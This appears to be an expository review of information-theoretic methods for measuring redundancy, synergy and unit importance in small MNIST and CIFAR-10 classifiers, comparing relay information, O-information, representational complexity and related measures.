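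Hintze and Adami compared two networks of the same size, each with 784 inputs, one layer of 20 hidden units and ten outputs. The units use tanh, a nonlinear function that maps a unit's total input to a number between −1 and 1. They trained the first network in the ordinary way, on all ten digits at once. The second, the composite network, consists of ten small networks with two hidden units and one output each. Each small network learned to distinguish one digit from the other nine. They then placed the ten pairs of hidden units side by side in one layer, set the weights between each pair and the other nine outputs to zero, and did no further training. The composite's output for 3 therefore depends only on the two units trained to distinguish 3s.

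The ordinary network reached 96% accuracy after 43 passes through the training images. The small networks took longer and reached 98%, but they had an easier task. On the usual mix of digits, a network that always answered "not a 3" would be right about 90% of the time.

This construction determines which two units feed each output, but not how they work together. Each hidden unit compares a weighted sum of pixels with a threshold. An output might be high only when both sums pass their thresholds, or each unit might add evidence separately. A pair can also affect how images of other digits are classified, because the ten outputs compete. For example, ablating the pair for 8 leaves the output for 3 unchanged but can change whether an image is classified as a 3 or an 8.

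*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial test system that also specifies how the members of each pair interact. Its 24 components include three redundant pairs, three synergistic pairs, components that matter on their own, and a few that matter little or not at all.

### Relay information

Hintze and Adami treat the hidden layer as a channel that passes information from the true label to the network's output. If the ten digits are equally common, the label has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of entropy, and a perfect classifier passes on all of it. To find out which units do this, they divide the hidden layer into a chosen set and the rest. The relay information of the chosen set is the information that the label, the output and the set all share, given the state of the rest:

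I_R = I(label; output; chosen set | rest).

The three-way term is the information that the label and the output share, minus what they still share once the state of the chosen set is known as well. The second part is zero if one uses the exact activations. The hidden units together determine the output, so for someone who knows all their states, the label adds nothing. The formula then reduces to

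I_R = I(label; output | rest),

which is how much the label still reveals about the output to someone who already knows the state of every other hidden unit.

The single-digit version of relay information replaces the label with a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the image is a 3, and uses only the output for that digit. If one image in ten is a 3, this version can be at most 0.469 bits.

Relay information includes a unit's unique and synergistic information and leaves out whatever is redundant with the rest of the layer. In the loop-and-stem code, the output for 9 is always right, so the two units together relay all 0.469 bits. The stem unit alone provides 0.144 bits, so the loop unit relays the other 0.325. The loop unit alone provides 0.269 bits, so the stem unit relays the other 0.200. The two relayed amounts add up to more than 0.469 because each includes the synergy. Two identical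 loop detectors would each have no relay information, because the other already provides the same information.

Hintze and Adami conditioned on the rest to avoid crediting a unit that plays no part in the computation but might merely copy the state of one that does. But conditioning on the copy also removes credit from the unit it copies.

### Shrinking the set one unit at a time

Twenty units form 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets, and testing them all for the ten digits took about 24 hours on a desktop computer. Hintze and Adami's alternative is a greedy algorithm that starts with all 20 units and tries leaving out each one in turn. It permanently discards the unit whose removal leaves the most information, then repeats this with the remaining 19 until only one is left. This takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 evaluations per digit, and about 30 seconds for all ten digits.

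The algorithm's behaviour depends on how it scores the sets. If it uses relay information as defined above, discarding one of two copies appears to lose everything, because the discarded copy now belongs to "the rest" and already reveals the answer. Hintze and Adami describe the opposite, that discarding a copy loses nothing. Their proof that the algorithm works also uses a simpler score, which is the information the remaining units carry about the output, regardless of what the discarded units would reveal. The examples below use this simpler score except where they compare the two.

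Hintze and Adami checked the greedy algorithm by comparing its choices with the results of the exhaustive search. Fewer than 0.9% of the sets had more information than the greedy choice. They attribute these cases to errors in estimating entropy from a limited number of images and to redundant sets.

This is a good result for large sets, but it shows little about pairs. Almost three quarters of all possible sets have between 8 and 12 units, and only about 0.02% (190 sets) are pairs. The greedy algorithm could choose the worst pair for a digit without noticeably changing the overall figure. Checking whether the algorithm recovers the known pairs in the composite is a more direct test.

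### Pairs in one network, overlapping sets in the other

Hintze and Adami gave each hidden unit two scores for each digit. Its essentiality is the information lost by removing it from the full layer. Its importance is the total information lost by the time the greedy search has discarded it.

In the composite network, both scores picked out the right pair for each digit, apart from some noise. The clearest exception was unit 16, which appeared to relay information about 1s but had no essentiality for them. A unit trained on one digit can easily correlate with another digit with a similar shape, even if it has no connection to that digit's output.

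The ordinary network had no such pairs. Information about each digit was spread over many units, the sets for different digits overlapped heavily, and units with high importance often had low essentiality. Hintze and Adami call this "smearing" and conclude that many of the units are redundant. They attribute the smearing to backpropagation, the standard training method, which adjusts every weight according to its effect on the error and so tends to involve all the weights in recognizing every digit.

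The evidence for spreading is stronger than the evidence for redundancy, because it isn't clear which score Hintze and Adami used to calculate essentiality. With relay information as they define it, the loss from removing one unit equals the information that unit provides on its own. An ordinary unit would then have low essentiality whenever it provided little information about a digit by itself, even if no other unit duplicated it. With the plain score, low essentiality does indicate redundancy, but the composite's high scores are then puzzling. The other nine pairs would usually be enough to identify a 3 by exclusion, because none of them would be signalling its own digit, so removing one of the units for 3 should lose little information.

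Hintze and Adami also tested whether the sets with high relay information matter to the network's behaviour. They ablated sets of units by fixing their activations at zero, which is the middle of a tanh unit's range, not its "off" state. Larger sets relay more information and tend to do more damage when ablated, so the analysis included set size as a separate variable. Relay information about a digit explained at least 75% of the variance in the ablation effects in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, and it had a much stronger influence than set size.

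A high figure for the composite is partly due to its design. For any one digit, sets differ mainly in whether they contain neither, one or both of the units that feed that digit's output, and this affects both relay information and ablation damage. The ordinary network is the harder test, and up to 55% of the variance remained unexplained for some digits. Hintze and Adami suggest that the relationship is weaker there because the information is spread more broadly. That would fit the previous section's results for pairs of units, where the damage from an ablation depended on how much margin the remaining units left.

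### Sets that lose everything when one unit goes

In some sets, removing any one unit leaves the others with no information at all. The earlier XOR pair is the simplest example.

The greedy search can undervalue a unit in such a set. For an XOR pair, it records a loss of 1 bit when it discards the first unit and 0 when it then discards the second, even though the target depends equally on both. Hintze and Adami's importance score solves this by adding up all the losses so far. The table shows the plain score, in bits, for the three pairs from the section on redundancy and synergy.

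| Target | One unit read alone | Loss from the first removal | Loss from the second removal | Importance of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a shared bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.5 and 0.811 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

Useful units can look useless when they are scored one at a time, as happens to the XOR pair when each unit is read alone and to the two copies when each is removed alone from the full set. The importance score is correct for the XOR pair, but it gives all the credit for a copied bit to whichever copy the search happens to keep. In a network with many redundant units, small estimation errors would often determine which units the search keeps, separately for each digit. This may explain some of the disorder in the ordinary network's importance scores.

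Hintze and Adami call the information in such sets "encrypted", following *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022). Bohm and colleagues used simulated evolution to produce small networks of logic gates that had to repeat a stream of random bits after various delays. Of 250 runs, 100 produced a network that did this perfectly. Some of these networks stored each bit in a single memory unit. In another, two memory units together determined one of the outputs, although neither alone provided any information about it.

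The second network encrypted a bit and then decrypted it. One memory unit held the XOR of an earlier bit and the bit after it, and the other held only the later bit. The XOR of the two units cancelled the later bit and recovered the earlier one. The one-time pad works the same way. This cipher combines a message with a random key of the same length, so that neither the key nor the encrypted message alone gives any information about the original message. In a more complex network, one output required three memory units.

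Bohm and colleagues measure this with what they call fragmentation, the size of the smallest set of units that predicts a target to a chosen accuracy. They test single units, then pairs, then triples, and so on until a set reaches that accuracy. This search can find an encrypted pair that a unit-by-unit search could miss, but it becomes impractical if the smallest adequate set is large, and they say it is limited to small networks for now.

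Their networks had logic gates that can compute XOR directly, whereas the digit classifiers' outputs depend on weighted sums of the hidden units, which can't. A weighted sum can still use a unit that provides no information by itself. Suppose one unit counts how many of two features, loops and heavy ink, are present, and a second unit is 1 for heavy ink and 0 otherwise. If loops and heavy ink are independent, the second unit provides no information about loops, but subtracting it from the first gives a perfect loop detector.

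### When the greedy search goes wrong

The greedy search can fail with only three units. Let units 1 and 2 be independent fair coins, and let the target be their XOR. Unit 3 copies the target but is wrong 10% of the time. Alone, unit 3 provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the target, while units 1 and 2 each provide none.

| Units kept | Information about the target (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
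| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.531 |
| 1, or 2 | 0 |

The search first discards unit 3, because the two coins already determine the target. It then has to discard one of the coins, which leaves a single unit that provides 0 bits. The best single unit was unit 3. No search that removes units one at a time could find the best set of every size here, because the best pair doesn't contain the best single unit.

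With relay information as defined, the order changes. One of the coins goes first, then unit 3, and the other coin remains. Alone, this coin still provides 0 bits, but its relay information is 0.469 bits because it resolves everything that the other two units leave uncertain. Unit 3 has no relay information because the coins resolve everything without it. The last coin is therefore the right choice as measured by relay information. Whether the search has failed depends on whether the goal is to find the unit that is most informative alone or the one that the others can least replace.

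Hintze and Adami prove that the search is never deceptive as long as the network doesn't encode information redundantly. A search is deceptive if removing two units together would lose less information than removing the single unit that seemed to lose the least. Their proof is that removing a second unit can never restore information, so removing a pair loses at least as much as removing either member alone, which in turn loses at least as much as removing the unit the search chose.

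The three-unit example is consistent with this proof. Removing unit 3 loses no information, while removing both coins loses 0.469 bits. But finding the best single unit requires comparing different ways of removing two units. Removing unit 3 and one coin loses a full bit, which is more than removing both coins loses. The proof compares removing one unit with removing two, so it can't guarantee that the search finds the best set of each size.

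The example falls under their exception for redundancy. Unit 3 duplicates part of what the coins provide jointly, but it is statistically independent of each coin, so checking which of the three units correlate would not reveal the redundancy. Hintze and Adami's own illustration also involves sets of units. Three units relay the information, and two others together carry the same information. Removing any one of the five loses no information, so the search may keep either the pair or the trio.

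They suggest that the search could follow every branch when several removals are equally good, but they didn't try this because it would take much longer and they didn't expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks. That expectation seems to conflict with their conclusion that the ordinary network has many redundant units. The comparison with all possible sets is better evidence that the failures are rare in this network.

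Statisticians worked on the general problem of choosing a few good measurements from many candidates before neural networks of this kind existed. Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, showed that the possible sets can rank in any order by their best achievable error rate, except that adding a measurement to a set can't make its rate worse. No known step-by-step method is therefore guaranteed to find the best set of a given size without checking them all.

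Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, extended this result to measurements with any finite number of levels. They also proved that finding the smallest set that classifies as well as the full set is much easier. One can remove measurements one at a time as long as the error rate doesn't rise. This works if every combination of values can occur and each combination has a single most likely class.

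The three-unit example meets both conditions, and the greedy search finds units 1 and 2, the smallest set that loses no information. It fails only when it goes on to reduce the set to a single unit. Exact copies violate the first condition, because two copies can never have different values, and then there may be several smallest sets. Hintze and Adami's method is therefore more reliable for finding which units are enough to preserve all the information than for finding the most informative set of two or three units.

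### Reducing each activation to two levels

To calculate entropies, Hintze and Adami first reduced each unit's activation to two levels, high and low. Such a step is common because information estimates for a deterministic network with continuous activations depend on how the activations are divided into levels, and researchers disagree about how to divide them. In earlier work, they had split each unit's activations at the median. This puts half the images in each level, even for a unit that is high for one digit and low for the other nine. Here they used a clustering method that looks for two natural groups, which can differ greatly in size.

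Reducing activations to two levels can hide part of a joint code. In the loop-and-ink example, the first unit has three levels, and the two units together reveal with certainty whether there is a loop. If the first unit's activations of 1 and 2 both count as "high", the pair reveals whether there is a loop only when the ink is light, and the information it provides falls from 1 bit to 0.5. The network uses the exact activations, so it loses no information, but an experimenter who relied on the reduced values would underestimate how much the pair provides.

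The reduction also makes it possible to estimate probabilities from a limited number of images. Twenty two-level units have 1,048,576 possible patterns, far more than the 60,000 training images. If the network used all of them equally, the rule of thumb that Hintze and Adami cite would give an error of about 12.6 bits, almost four times the entropy of the label. But they found that the hidden layer had an entropy of only 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common patterns, for which the same rule gives an error of about 0.0001 bits. The real error is probably larger, because the rule counts every pattern that occurs, and there may be many rare patterns that add little to the entropy.

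A hidden layer with about ten patterns would have roughly one pattern of highs and lows per digit. Redundancy would then be almost unavoidable. If units were chosen one at a time to tell the ten digits apart, each new unit would be needed only if it separated digits that the previous ones confused, and ten digits require at most nine such separations. At least 11 of the 20 units could therefore be removed without making any two digits' patterns identical. In the best case, four units would be enough, because they have 16 possible patterns. A unit would be essential for distinguishing two digits only if it were the only one whose level differed between them, as the loop unit is for the 9 and the 4.

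This supports Hintze and Adami's conclusion that the ordinary network is redundant, but suggests a more general cause than backpropagation. Any training method that produced one pattern per digit in a layer of 20 two-level units would give an observer more units than needed to tell the digits apart. The network may still classify worse without the extra units, because its output weights stay fixed when an experimenter removes a unit.

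The size of the layer is another limit. The number of evaluations in the greedy search grows with the square of the number of units, and Hintze and Adami estimate that a layer of 1,000 units would take about 24 hours. By the same arithmetic, the 2,048 final features of a ResNet-50 would take about three and a half days. But having a thousand classes instead of ten would mean many more patterns to sample and fewer images of each class. Hintze and Adami tested only one small layer and left convolutional networks for future work.

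### Training methods and the spread of information

Hintze and Adami expected the distribution of information to depend on the training method. A few months later, Hintze and three other researchers tested one possible influence, dropout, in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Sardar, Khan and colleagues, 2023). Dropout disables randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The researchers trained 100 digit networks, again with 20 hidden units, at each of several dropout rates until each network reached at least 96% accuracy. They then used the greedy search to calculate the importance of every unit for every digit, and combined the results into a single measure of how much the digits shared units.

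Dropout increased the sharing over a wide range of rates, as one would expect if a network becomes robust to missing units by encoding the same information in several of them. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, networks trained with dropout also had more redundancy and withstood the loss of units much better than networks trained without it.

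Sardar and colleagues also tested how easily small, deliberate changes to the pixels could fool each network. Networks in which the digits shared fewer units were harder to fool. The researchers suggest that training methods should aim to reduce sharing, but their evidence for a causal link is limited. They pooled the networks from all dropout rates, and higher rates both increased sharing and made the networks easier to fool. The two could therefore be correlated even if sharing had no effect on robustness.

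A second measure gave different results. Sardar and colleagues calculated how strongly each weight affected the error for each digit, and compared the results across digits. By this measure, dropout made the digits more separate, and networks with more separate digits were easier to fool. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Whether a network keeps its classes apart therefore depends on whether it is judged by its weights or by the information in its hidden units.

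The group had previously found that networks produced by simulated evolution concentrate information in fewer units, but Sardar and colleagues knew of no form of backpropagation that does the same. More recently, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reported specialised groups in shared networks trained to apply several rules, in one case arithmetic rules applied to pairs of MNIST digits. The part of the network extracted for each rule retained more of its accuracy on that rule than on the others. These parts correspond to different calculations, not different classes. A network that classifies digits performs one calculation with ten possible answers, and can use the same strokes and gaps as evidence for several of them.

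## Measuring how many units must be read at once

Hintze and Adami's search scores each unit separately for each digit, which makes it hard to compare whole layers. Two other studies of small digit classifiers measured whole layers, and their results seem to disagree. In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) found mostly redundancy in the first layer and mostly synergy in the last. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) found that an observer can learn something about the digit from fewer units at once in later layers than in earlier ones.

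### Weighing redundancy against synergy

Clauw and colleagues used the O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*. For *n* variables Z_1 to Z_n, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [H(Z_j) − H(Z_−j)], summed over the variables *j*,

where H is entropy, Z is all the variables together, and Z_−j is all of them except Z_j. If Ω is positive, redundancy outweighs synergy. If it is negative, synergy outweighs redundancy.

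Ω is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation, two older measures of how strongly variables depend on one another. The total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. The dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the sum of the entropy each variable has left once the others are known. Three copies of a fair coin have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit, so Ω is 1. Two independent fair coins and their XOR have a total correlation of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Any two of them determine the third, so no variable has any entropy left once the others are known. The dual total correlation is therefore 2 bits, and Ω is −1.

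For two variables, Ω is always zero. For two units and a label, it equals redundancy minus synergy, which is −0.189 bits in the AND example from the first section. Ω therefore doesn't reveal synergy when redundancy is greater, as Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*.

Clauw and colleagues trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, to at least 96% accuracy on MNIST. In every layer, they looked for the sets of units that, together with the digit label, had the highest and lowest O-information. They tried all 38,760 sets of six units in each layer, and built larger sets by adding one unit at a time to the best set so far. Two of the three researchers had used a similar search on recordings from a monkey's brain. In *Quantifying Dynamical High-Order Interdependencies From the O-Information*, Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues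 (2021) found synergistic groups that included neurons with no information of their own about the monkey's decision.

In the digit networks, redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy dominated the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the first layer detects features that many classes share, such as edges, while the last layer specialises in particular classes. They acknowledge that their result seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues, who found redundancy in the last layers, and attribute the difference to the earlier study's reliance on information from one unit at a time.

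Their figures describe the most redundant and most synergistic sets in each layer, and a typical set could be quite different. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes another limitation, that the O-information doesn't show whether a specific feature interacts with the others synergistically or redundantly. It proposes a separate average for each feature instead.

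### Retraining only the synergistic units

Clauw and colleagues also tested whether the synergistic units matter for classification. To avoid the unfamiliar states that ablation produces, they reset the most synergistic units in each layer to their starting weights and retrained them with the other units frozen. The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a network contains a smaller network that could match its accuracy if trained alone.

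Retraining the synergistic units lost less accuracy than retraining units chosen at random or by either of two estimates of how much information each unit carries about the digit. Retraining the units with the most individual information did about as well as retraining random ones.

This is reasonable evidence that units that are good individually don't necessarily make a good group. Ranking units individually can select several near-copies of the same detector. Searching for low O-information tends to avoid copies, so its advantage might come from variety rather than synergy itself. A useful control would be to choose units that overlap as little as possible but have no particular synergy.

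It is also unclear what the retrained units have in common with the original ones. Before training, units in a fully connected layer differ only in their random starting weights. If the frozen units contribute nothing, any advantage of the synergistic set must come from those starting weights, and the units may learn different features the second time. If the frozen units still pass on their activations, the retrained units may do well because they complement the frozen ones. Clauw and colleagues don't specify which arrangement they used. Either way, the test, like any retraining, measures what the units can learn rather than how much the original network relied on them.

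### Information atoms

Ehrlich and colleagues started from partial information decomposition, which divides information into parts called information atoms. Each atom is the information that an observer can obtain from certain sets of units and from no others. The atoms become more varied when there are more than two units.

The three-unit example from the previous section, with two coins and a noisy copy of their XOR, has two such atoms. The noisy copy's 0.531 bits are available from unit 3, or from units 1 and 2 together. The remaining 0.469 bits are available only from units 1 and 2 together.

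The size of the smallest set that provides an atom is its degree of synergy, which is 1 for the larger atom here and 2 for the smaller one. Representational complexity is the average degree of synergy, weighted by how many bits each atom contains:

C = Σ (bits in the atom × its degree of synergy) / total bits.

The example has a complexity of 0.531 × 1 + 0.469 × 2 ≈ 1.47. Complexity ranges from 1, when single units can provide all the information, to the number of units, when an observer learns nothing without reading all of them.

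For two units, the formula reduces to 1 plus the synergistic share of the information. A copied bit has a complexity of 1. For AND, the first section's three synergy values (0.189, 0.311 and 0.5 bits out of 0.811) give complexities of 1.23, 1.38 and 1.62.

Ehrlich and colleagues used another definition, based on "shared exclusions". The redundancy between two units is what an observer learns about the class from being told that at least one of the units is in its actual state. Suppose two independent on-off units encode four equally common classes. Being told this rules out one of the four classes, which provides log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. These bits count as redundancy, so an equal amount must count as synergy, and the complexity is 1 + 0.415/2 = 1.21. Under a definition in which independent units can't be redundant, the complexity would be exactly 1.

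The same hint is misleading about XOR. If the units are independent and each is on or off with equal probability, the hint lowers the probability of the right answer from 1/2 to 1/3. The redundancy is then −0.585 bits and the complexity is 1.42, although neither unit alone gives any information about the answer. The effect is much weaker when each unit has more levels. For an XOR of two eight-level units, each counted as high or low, Ehrlich and colleagues report a complexity of 1.89, close to the maximum of 2.

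| Code | Representational complexity |
|---|---|
| 4 classes, one unit for each | 1 |
| 4 classes as two binary digits, each stored in two units | 1.21 |
| 16 classes as four binary digits, one unit for each digit | 1.67 |
| 16 classes, one unit for each | 1 |
| XOR of two eight-level units | 1.89 |
| Odd-or-even count of high units among three eight-level units | 2.83 |

The 16-class binary code has a complexity of only 1.67, even though identifying a class requires all four units, because complexity is an average over pieces of information and many of those pieces require fewer units. The codes with one unit per class have a complexity of 1 because the active unit alone identifies the class. An observer who had to choose a unit in advance would usually choose an inactive one and learn less.

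For identifying whether a digit is a 9, the loop-and-stem code has a complexity between 1.12 and 1.43 under any definition without negative atoms. Yet ablating either unit makes the network miss every 9. Much of the information is about which digits aren't 9s, and one unit is often enough to tell, since an image without an upper loop can't be a 9. A class can therefore need two particular units even when its complexity is near 1.

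### Too many atoms for a wide layer

Five units have 7,579 atoms but only 31 measurable quantities, one for each non-empty set of units. Six units have more than 7.8 million atoms. Many applications avoid the problem by using two sources, as *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. Riedl and Rosas list calculating only the atoms of interest as another option.

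Ehrlich and colleagues computed the full decomposition for layers of five units and tried two shortcuts on a layer of ten. One was subsampling, in which they decomposed the information in five randomly chosen units. Subsampling can make the complexity look too low, because it misses any information that requires more than five units. It can also make the complexity look too high, because information that seems to require two of the chosen units may be available from a single unit outside the sample.

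The other shortcut, coarse-graining, treats groups of units as single sources. Ehrlich and colleagues combined the ten units into five pairs. They proved that if every group has *d* units, the true complexity is at least the coarse-grained value and at most *d* times that value. A coarse-grained complexity of 1.2 for the pairs would mean a true value between 1.2 and 2.4. The bounds are much less useful for a wide layer. Reducing the 2,048 final features of a ResNet-50 to five groups would put about 410 in each, so the upper bound would be about 410 times the lower one.

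### Complexity falls during training and from layer to layer

The main MNIST network had two hidden layers followed by three narrower ones of five tanh units each. Ehrlich and colleagues trained it from 20 different sets of starting weights, for 100,000 passes through the data. It classified nearly all the training images and about 95% of new ones correctly. Representational complexity fell during training in all three five-unit layers and was lower in each successive layer.

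The networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, had three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 128, 32, 5 and 5 units. They reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 68.9% on new ones. Complexity in the two five-unit layers stayed roughly level for about ten passes and then fell to nearly 1. It was again lower in the later layer.

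When a network has one output unit per digit, the low complexity of that output code might carry over to the hidden layers. To test this, the researchers trained MNIST networks to output the digit as a four-bit binary number, a code with a complexity of 1.46. Complexity in the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten passes, then fell below 1.46, so the hidden layers can be less complex than the output code.

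The trend over training also appeared with both shortcuts, although the subsampled values varied widely. The order of the layers was less robust. Ehrlich and colleagues compared their measure with one by Reing and colleagues, which averages over all sets of each size to find how much information each additional unit provides. On the same networks, Reing's measure fell only early in training and had no consistent order across layers. Reing's measure averages over all the units an observer might read, not just the most useful one, so for four classes with one unit each it gives 1.84 instead of 1.

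Five units can't give each of ten digits its own unit, but the complexity can still be near 1. Each unit in these networks had eight possible levels, so it could provide up to 3 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify a digit. The average could also hide a small but important conjunction. If telling 4s from 9s required two units and single units provided everything else, the complexity would be about 1.06, because that distinction accounts for only 0.2 bits. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest calculating complexity separately for each class, which would be a better test for such cases.

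They measured complexity mainly on the training images and found higher values on test images late in training. The gap was especially large when they assigned random labels to all the images, so that the networks could only memorise. These networks reached 30% accuracy on the training images and 10.2% on the test images, which is about chance. Any information in their hidden layers about the random test labels must have been coincidental. Coincidences are easier to find in an exact combination of five activations than in a single one, which probably explains much of the high complexity on the test images. The same effect may raise the values early in training with real labels, before the activations settle into a few common patterns.

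### The dispute over binned activations

Both studies followed a long argument about whether one can measure information in a neural network. Earlier researchers had divided activations into bins and calculated how much information each layer had about the image and the label. They reported that a network first fits its training data and then compresses its inputs by discarding irrelevant details. They also claimed that this compression explains why networks generalise to new images.

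Saxe and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, showed that these claims don't hold in general. Whether compression appears depends mainly on the units' nonlinear function. As weights grow, tanh activations cluster near −1 and 1, so more images fall into the same few bins. ReLU has no upper limit, and networks that used it showed no compression phase.

An ordinary network is deterministic and its activations are continuous, so two different images almost never produce the same activation in a tanh unit. An observer with unlimited precision could therefore identify the image and its label from a single unit. Every layer would contain all 3.32 bits about the digit, both before and after training, and the representational complexity would always be 1. Binning the activations gives more interesting values, but they depend on the bins. Ehrlich and colleagues,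 following Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues, explain that these values at best measure how closely the network groups similar images.

Goldfeld and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to every activation. Ehrlich and colleagues instead made the rounding part of the network. During training and testing, each unit in the layers they studied could output only one of eight values (four in the networks for the two shortcuts), and the next layer received only the rounded value. Five eight-level units have 32,768 possible patterns, fewer than the 60,000 training images, so some images must share a pattern. The amount of information in the layer then depends on the network rather than on the observer's choice of bins.

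They also treated the training images as the entire population, so they could calculate the probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from a sample. The drawback is that the results describe how the network encodes those particular images, including any coincidences among them. It is also unknown whether networks with ordinary activations learn similar codes.

Hintze and Adami's method doesn't have this protection, because they reduced activations to two levels only after training. Clauw and colleagues did not use bins, but their networks were also deterministic and continuous. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) argue that continuous estimators have the same basic problem as binning in such networks. The finite values Clauw and colleagues obtained come from their estimator's assumptions.

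### Why the two results can differ

A falling complexity and a negative O-information can occur together. Complexity depends on the smallest number of units that provide a piece of information, so adding copies of those units doesn't change it, but each copy raises the O-information. Clauw and colleagues also selected the most extreme sets in layers of 20 units, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues averaged over all the information in layers of five. A wide layer with a low average complexity can still contain some highly synergistic sets.

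The O-information has no designated target, so it also counts dependence among the units that is unrelated to the digit. Suppose two units behave like independent fair coin flips, a third unit is their XOR, and the label is independent of all three. The O-information of the four variables is still −1, and a search for synergy would select these units. Stramaglia and colleagues had shown how to avoid this by splitting the O-information into a part that involves only the units and a part that links them to the target, but Clauw and colleagues minimised the total. Counting all dependence makes sense when there is no label, as in *ALICE* (2026), which reports that six visual areas of the mouse brain carry overlapping information after a new image appears.

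Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, divide the total differently. The first part is the sum of the information each unit gives about the label on its own, minus the information all the units give together. The second part is the O-information among the units once the label is known, which is zero for two units but usually not for larger sets.

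Their results imply that the O-information can't be negative if the units are independent of one another among images of the same class. An ideal last layer, in which every activation depended only on the digit, would therefore show redundancy or no interaction, even if its code were conjunctive. In the loop-and-stem code, both units depend only on the digit. The O-information is about +0.007 bits with a ten-digit label, but −0.056 bits if the label records only whether the digit is a 9. Any true synergy with the ten-digit label in Clauw's last layers must come from units that vary together among images of the same digit, such as thick and thin 4s.

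The estimator could also have produced the apparent synergy. Clauw and colleagues used a Gaussian copula, which replaces each variable's values with their ranks, spreads the ranks along a bell curve, and calculates entropies from the correlations between pairs of variables. Avoiding bins was reasonable, because Gehlen and colleagues found that binned estimates make independent variables look strongly synergistic when there are fewer samples than possible combinations. Six units with eight bins each and a ten-valued label have 2,621,440 combinations, while the MNIST test set has 10,000 images. But a Gaussian estimate can't detect an XOR, in which no two variables are correlated. It mainly detects synergy when a variable follows a weighted sum of several others.

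This makes the treatment of the label important. Two of the baselines in the retraining test used estimators designed for separate classes, but Clauw and colleagues describe no such adjustment for the O-information. If they ranked the labels like any other variable, the calculation treated a 3 as lying between a 2 and a 4. A unit active only for 4s and 5s would then seem almost unrelated to the label. Ten units that each respond to a different digit would tend to look synergistic, because their weighted sum predicts the digit's numerical value much better than any one of them does. Such an estimate might therefore find more synergy in layers that specialise more in single classes.

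Another difference is that Clauw and colleagues measured each unit's total input before the ReLU, while Ehrlich and colleagues measured exactly the values that the quantized networks pass on. Measuring before the ReLU avoids the many identical zeros it produces, but includes differences among negative totals that the network discards.

### Counting copies and indispensable units

Gutknecht and colleagues returned to the MNIST networks that Ehrlich's group had trained, using ten of the runs and two measures that don't depend on how one defines the atoms. The average degree of redundancy is the number of single units that can provide a typical piece of information about the label. The average degree of vulnerability is the number of units whose individual loss would make that piece unavailable. If *I* is the information from the whole layer, the formulas are

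redundancy = Σ I(unit; label) / *I*,

vulnerability = Σ I(unit; label | all other units) / *I*.

The terms in the second sum closely resemble relay information for single units. Neither formula requires the atoms, and the number of terms grows linearly with the number of units.

| Three units | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| All copy the label | 3 | 0 |
| The label is the XOR of all three | 0 | 3 |
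| One unit copies the label, the others are unrelated | 1 | 1 |

Redundancy and vulnerability aren't opposites, since both can be zero for the same piece of information. This happens when any two of three units provide the information but no single unit does. An observer then has to read two units at once, yet the layer can lose any one of the three and still provide the information.

In every run of the digit networks, redundancy was higher in the two later five-unit layers than in the first. Vulnerability was lower in those later layers, and it fell during training in every layer. Gutknecht and colleagues conclude that information about the digit can be read from a growing number of single units. Representational complexity could not have shown this, because it is 1 whether only one unit or each of the five carries the information.

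These results agree with Ehrlich's and are opposite to Clauw's. They make it less likely that Ehrlich's trend is only a product of the shared-exclusions definition. They can't show what happened in Clauw's networks, which were wider and had continuous activations. The most direct comparison would be to train quantized networks with Clauw's layer sizes and calculate the O-information along with these two measures.

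Averages over a whole layer can still hide a joint code. Gutknecht and colleagues give an example with a two-bit label, in which one bit is the XOR of two units and each of two more units copies the second bit. Redundancy and vulnerability are both 1 for the four units together, just as they would be if each piece of information belonged to a single unit. When the pairs are measured separately, the XOR pair has a redundancy of 0 and a vulnerability of 2, and the copying pair has a redundancy of 2 and a vulnerability of 0. An experimenter who suspects a conjunction therefore has to choose which subset of units to examine.

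They also compared vulnerability with the effects of ablation by setting the units in the five-unit layers to zero one at a time. Units that contributed more to a layer's vulnerability tended to cause larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over all three layers (0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the individual layers). Common shortcuts, such as the size of a unit's weights or the statistics of its activations, mostly failed to predict these drops.

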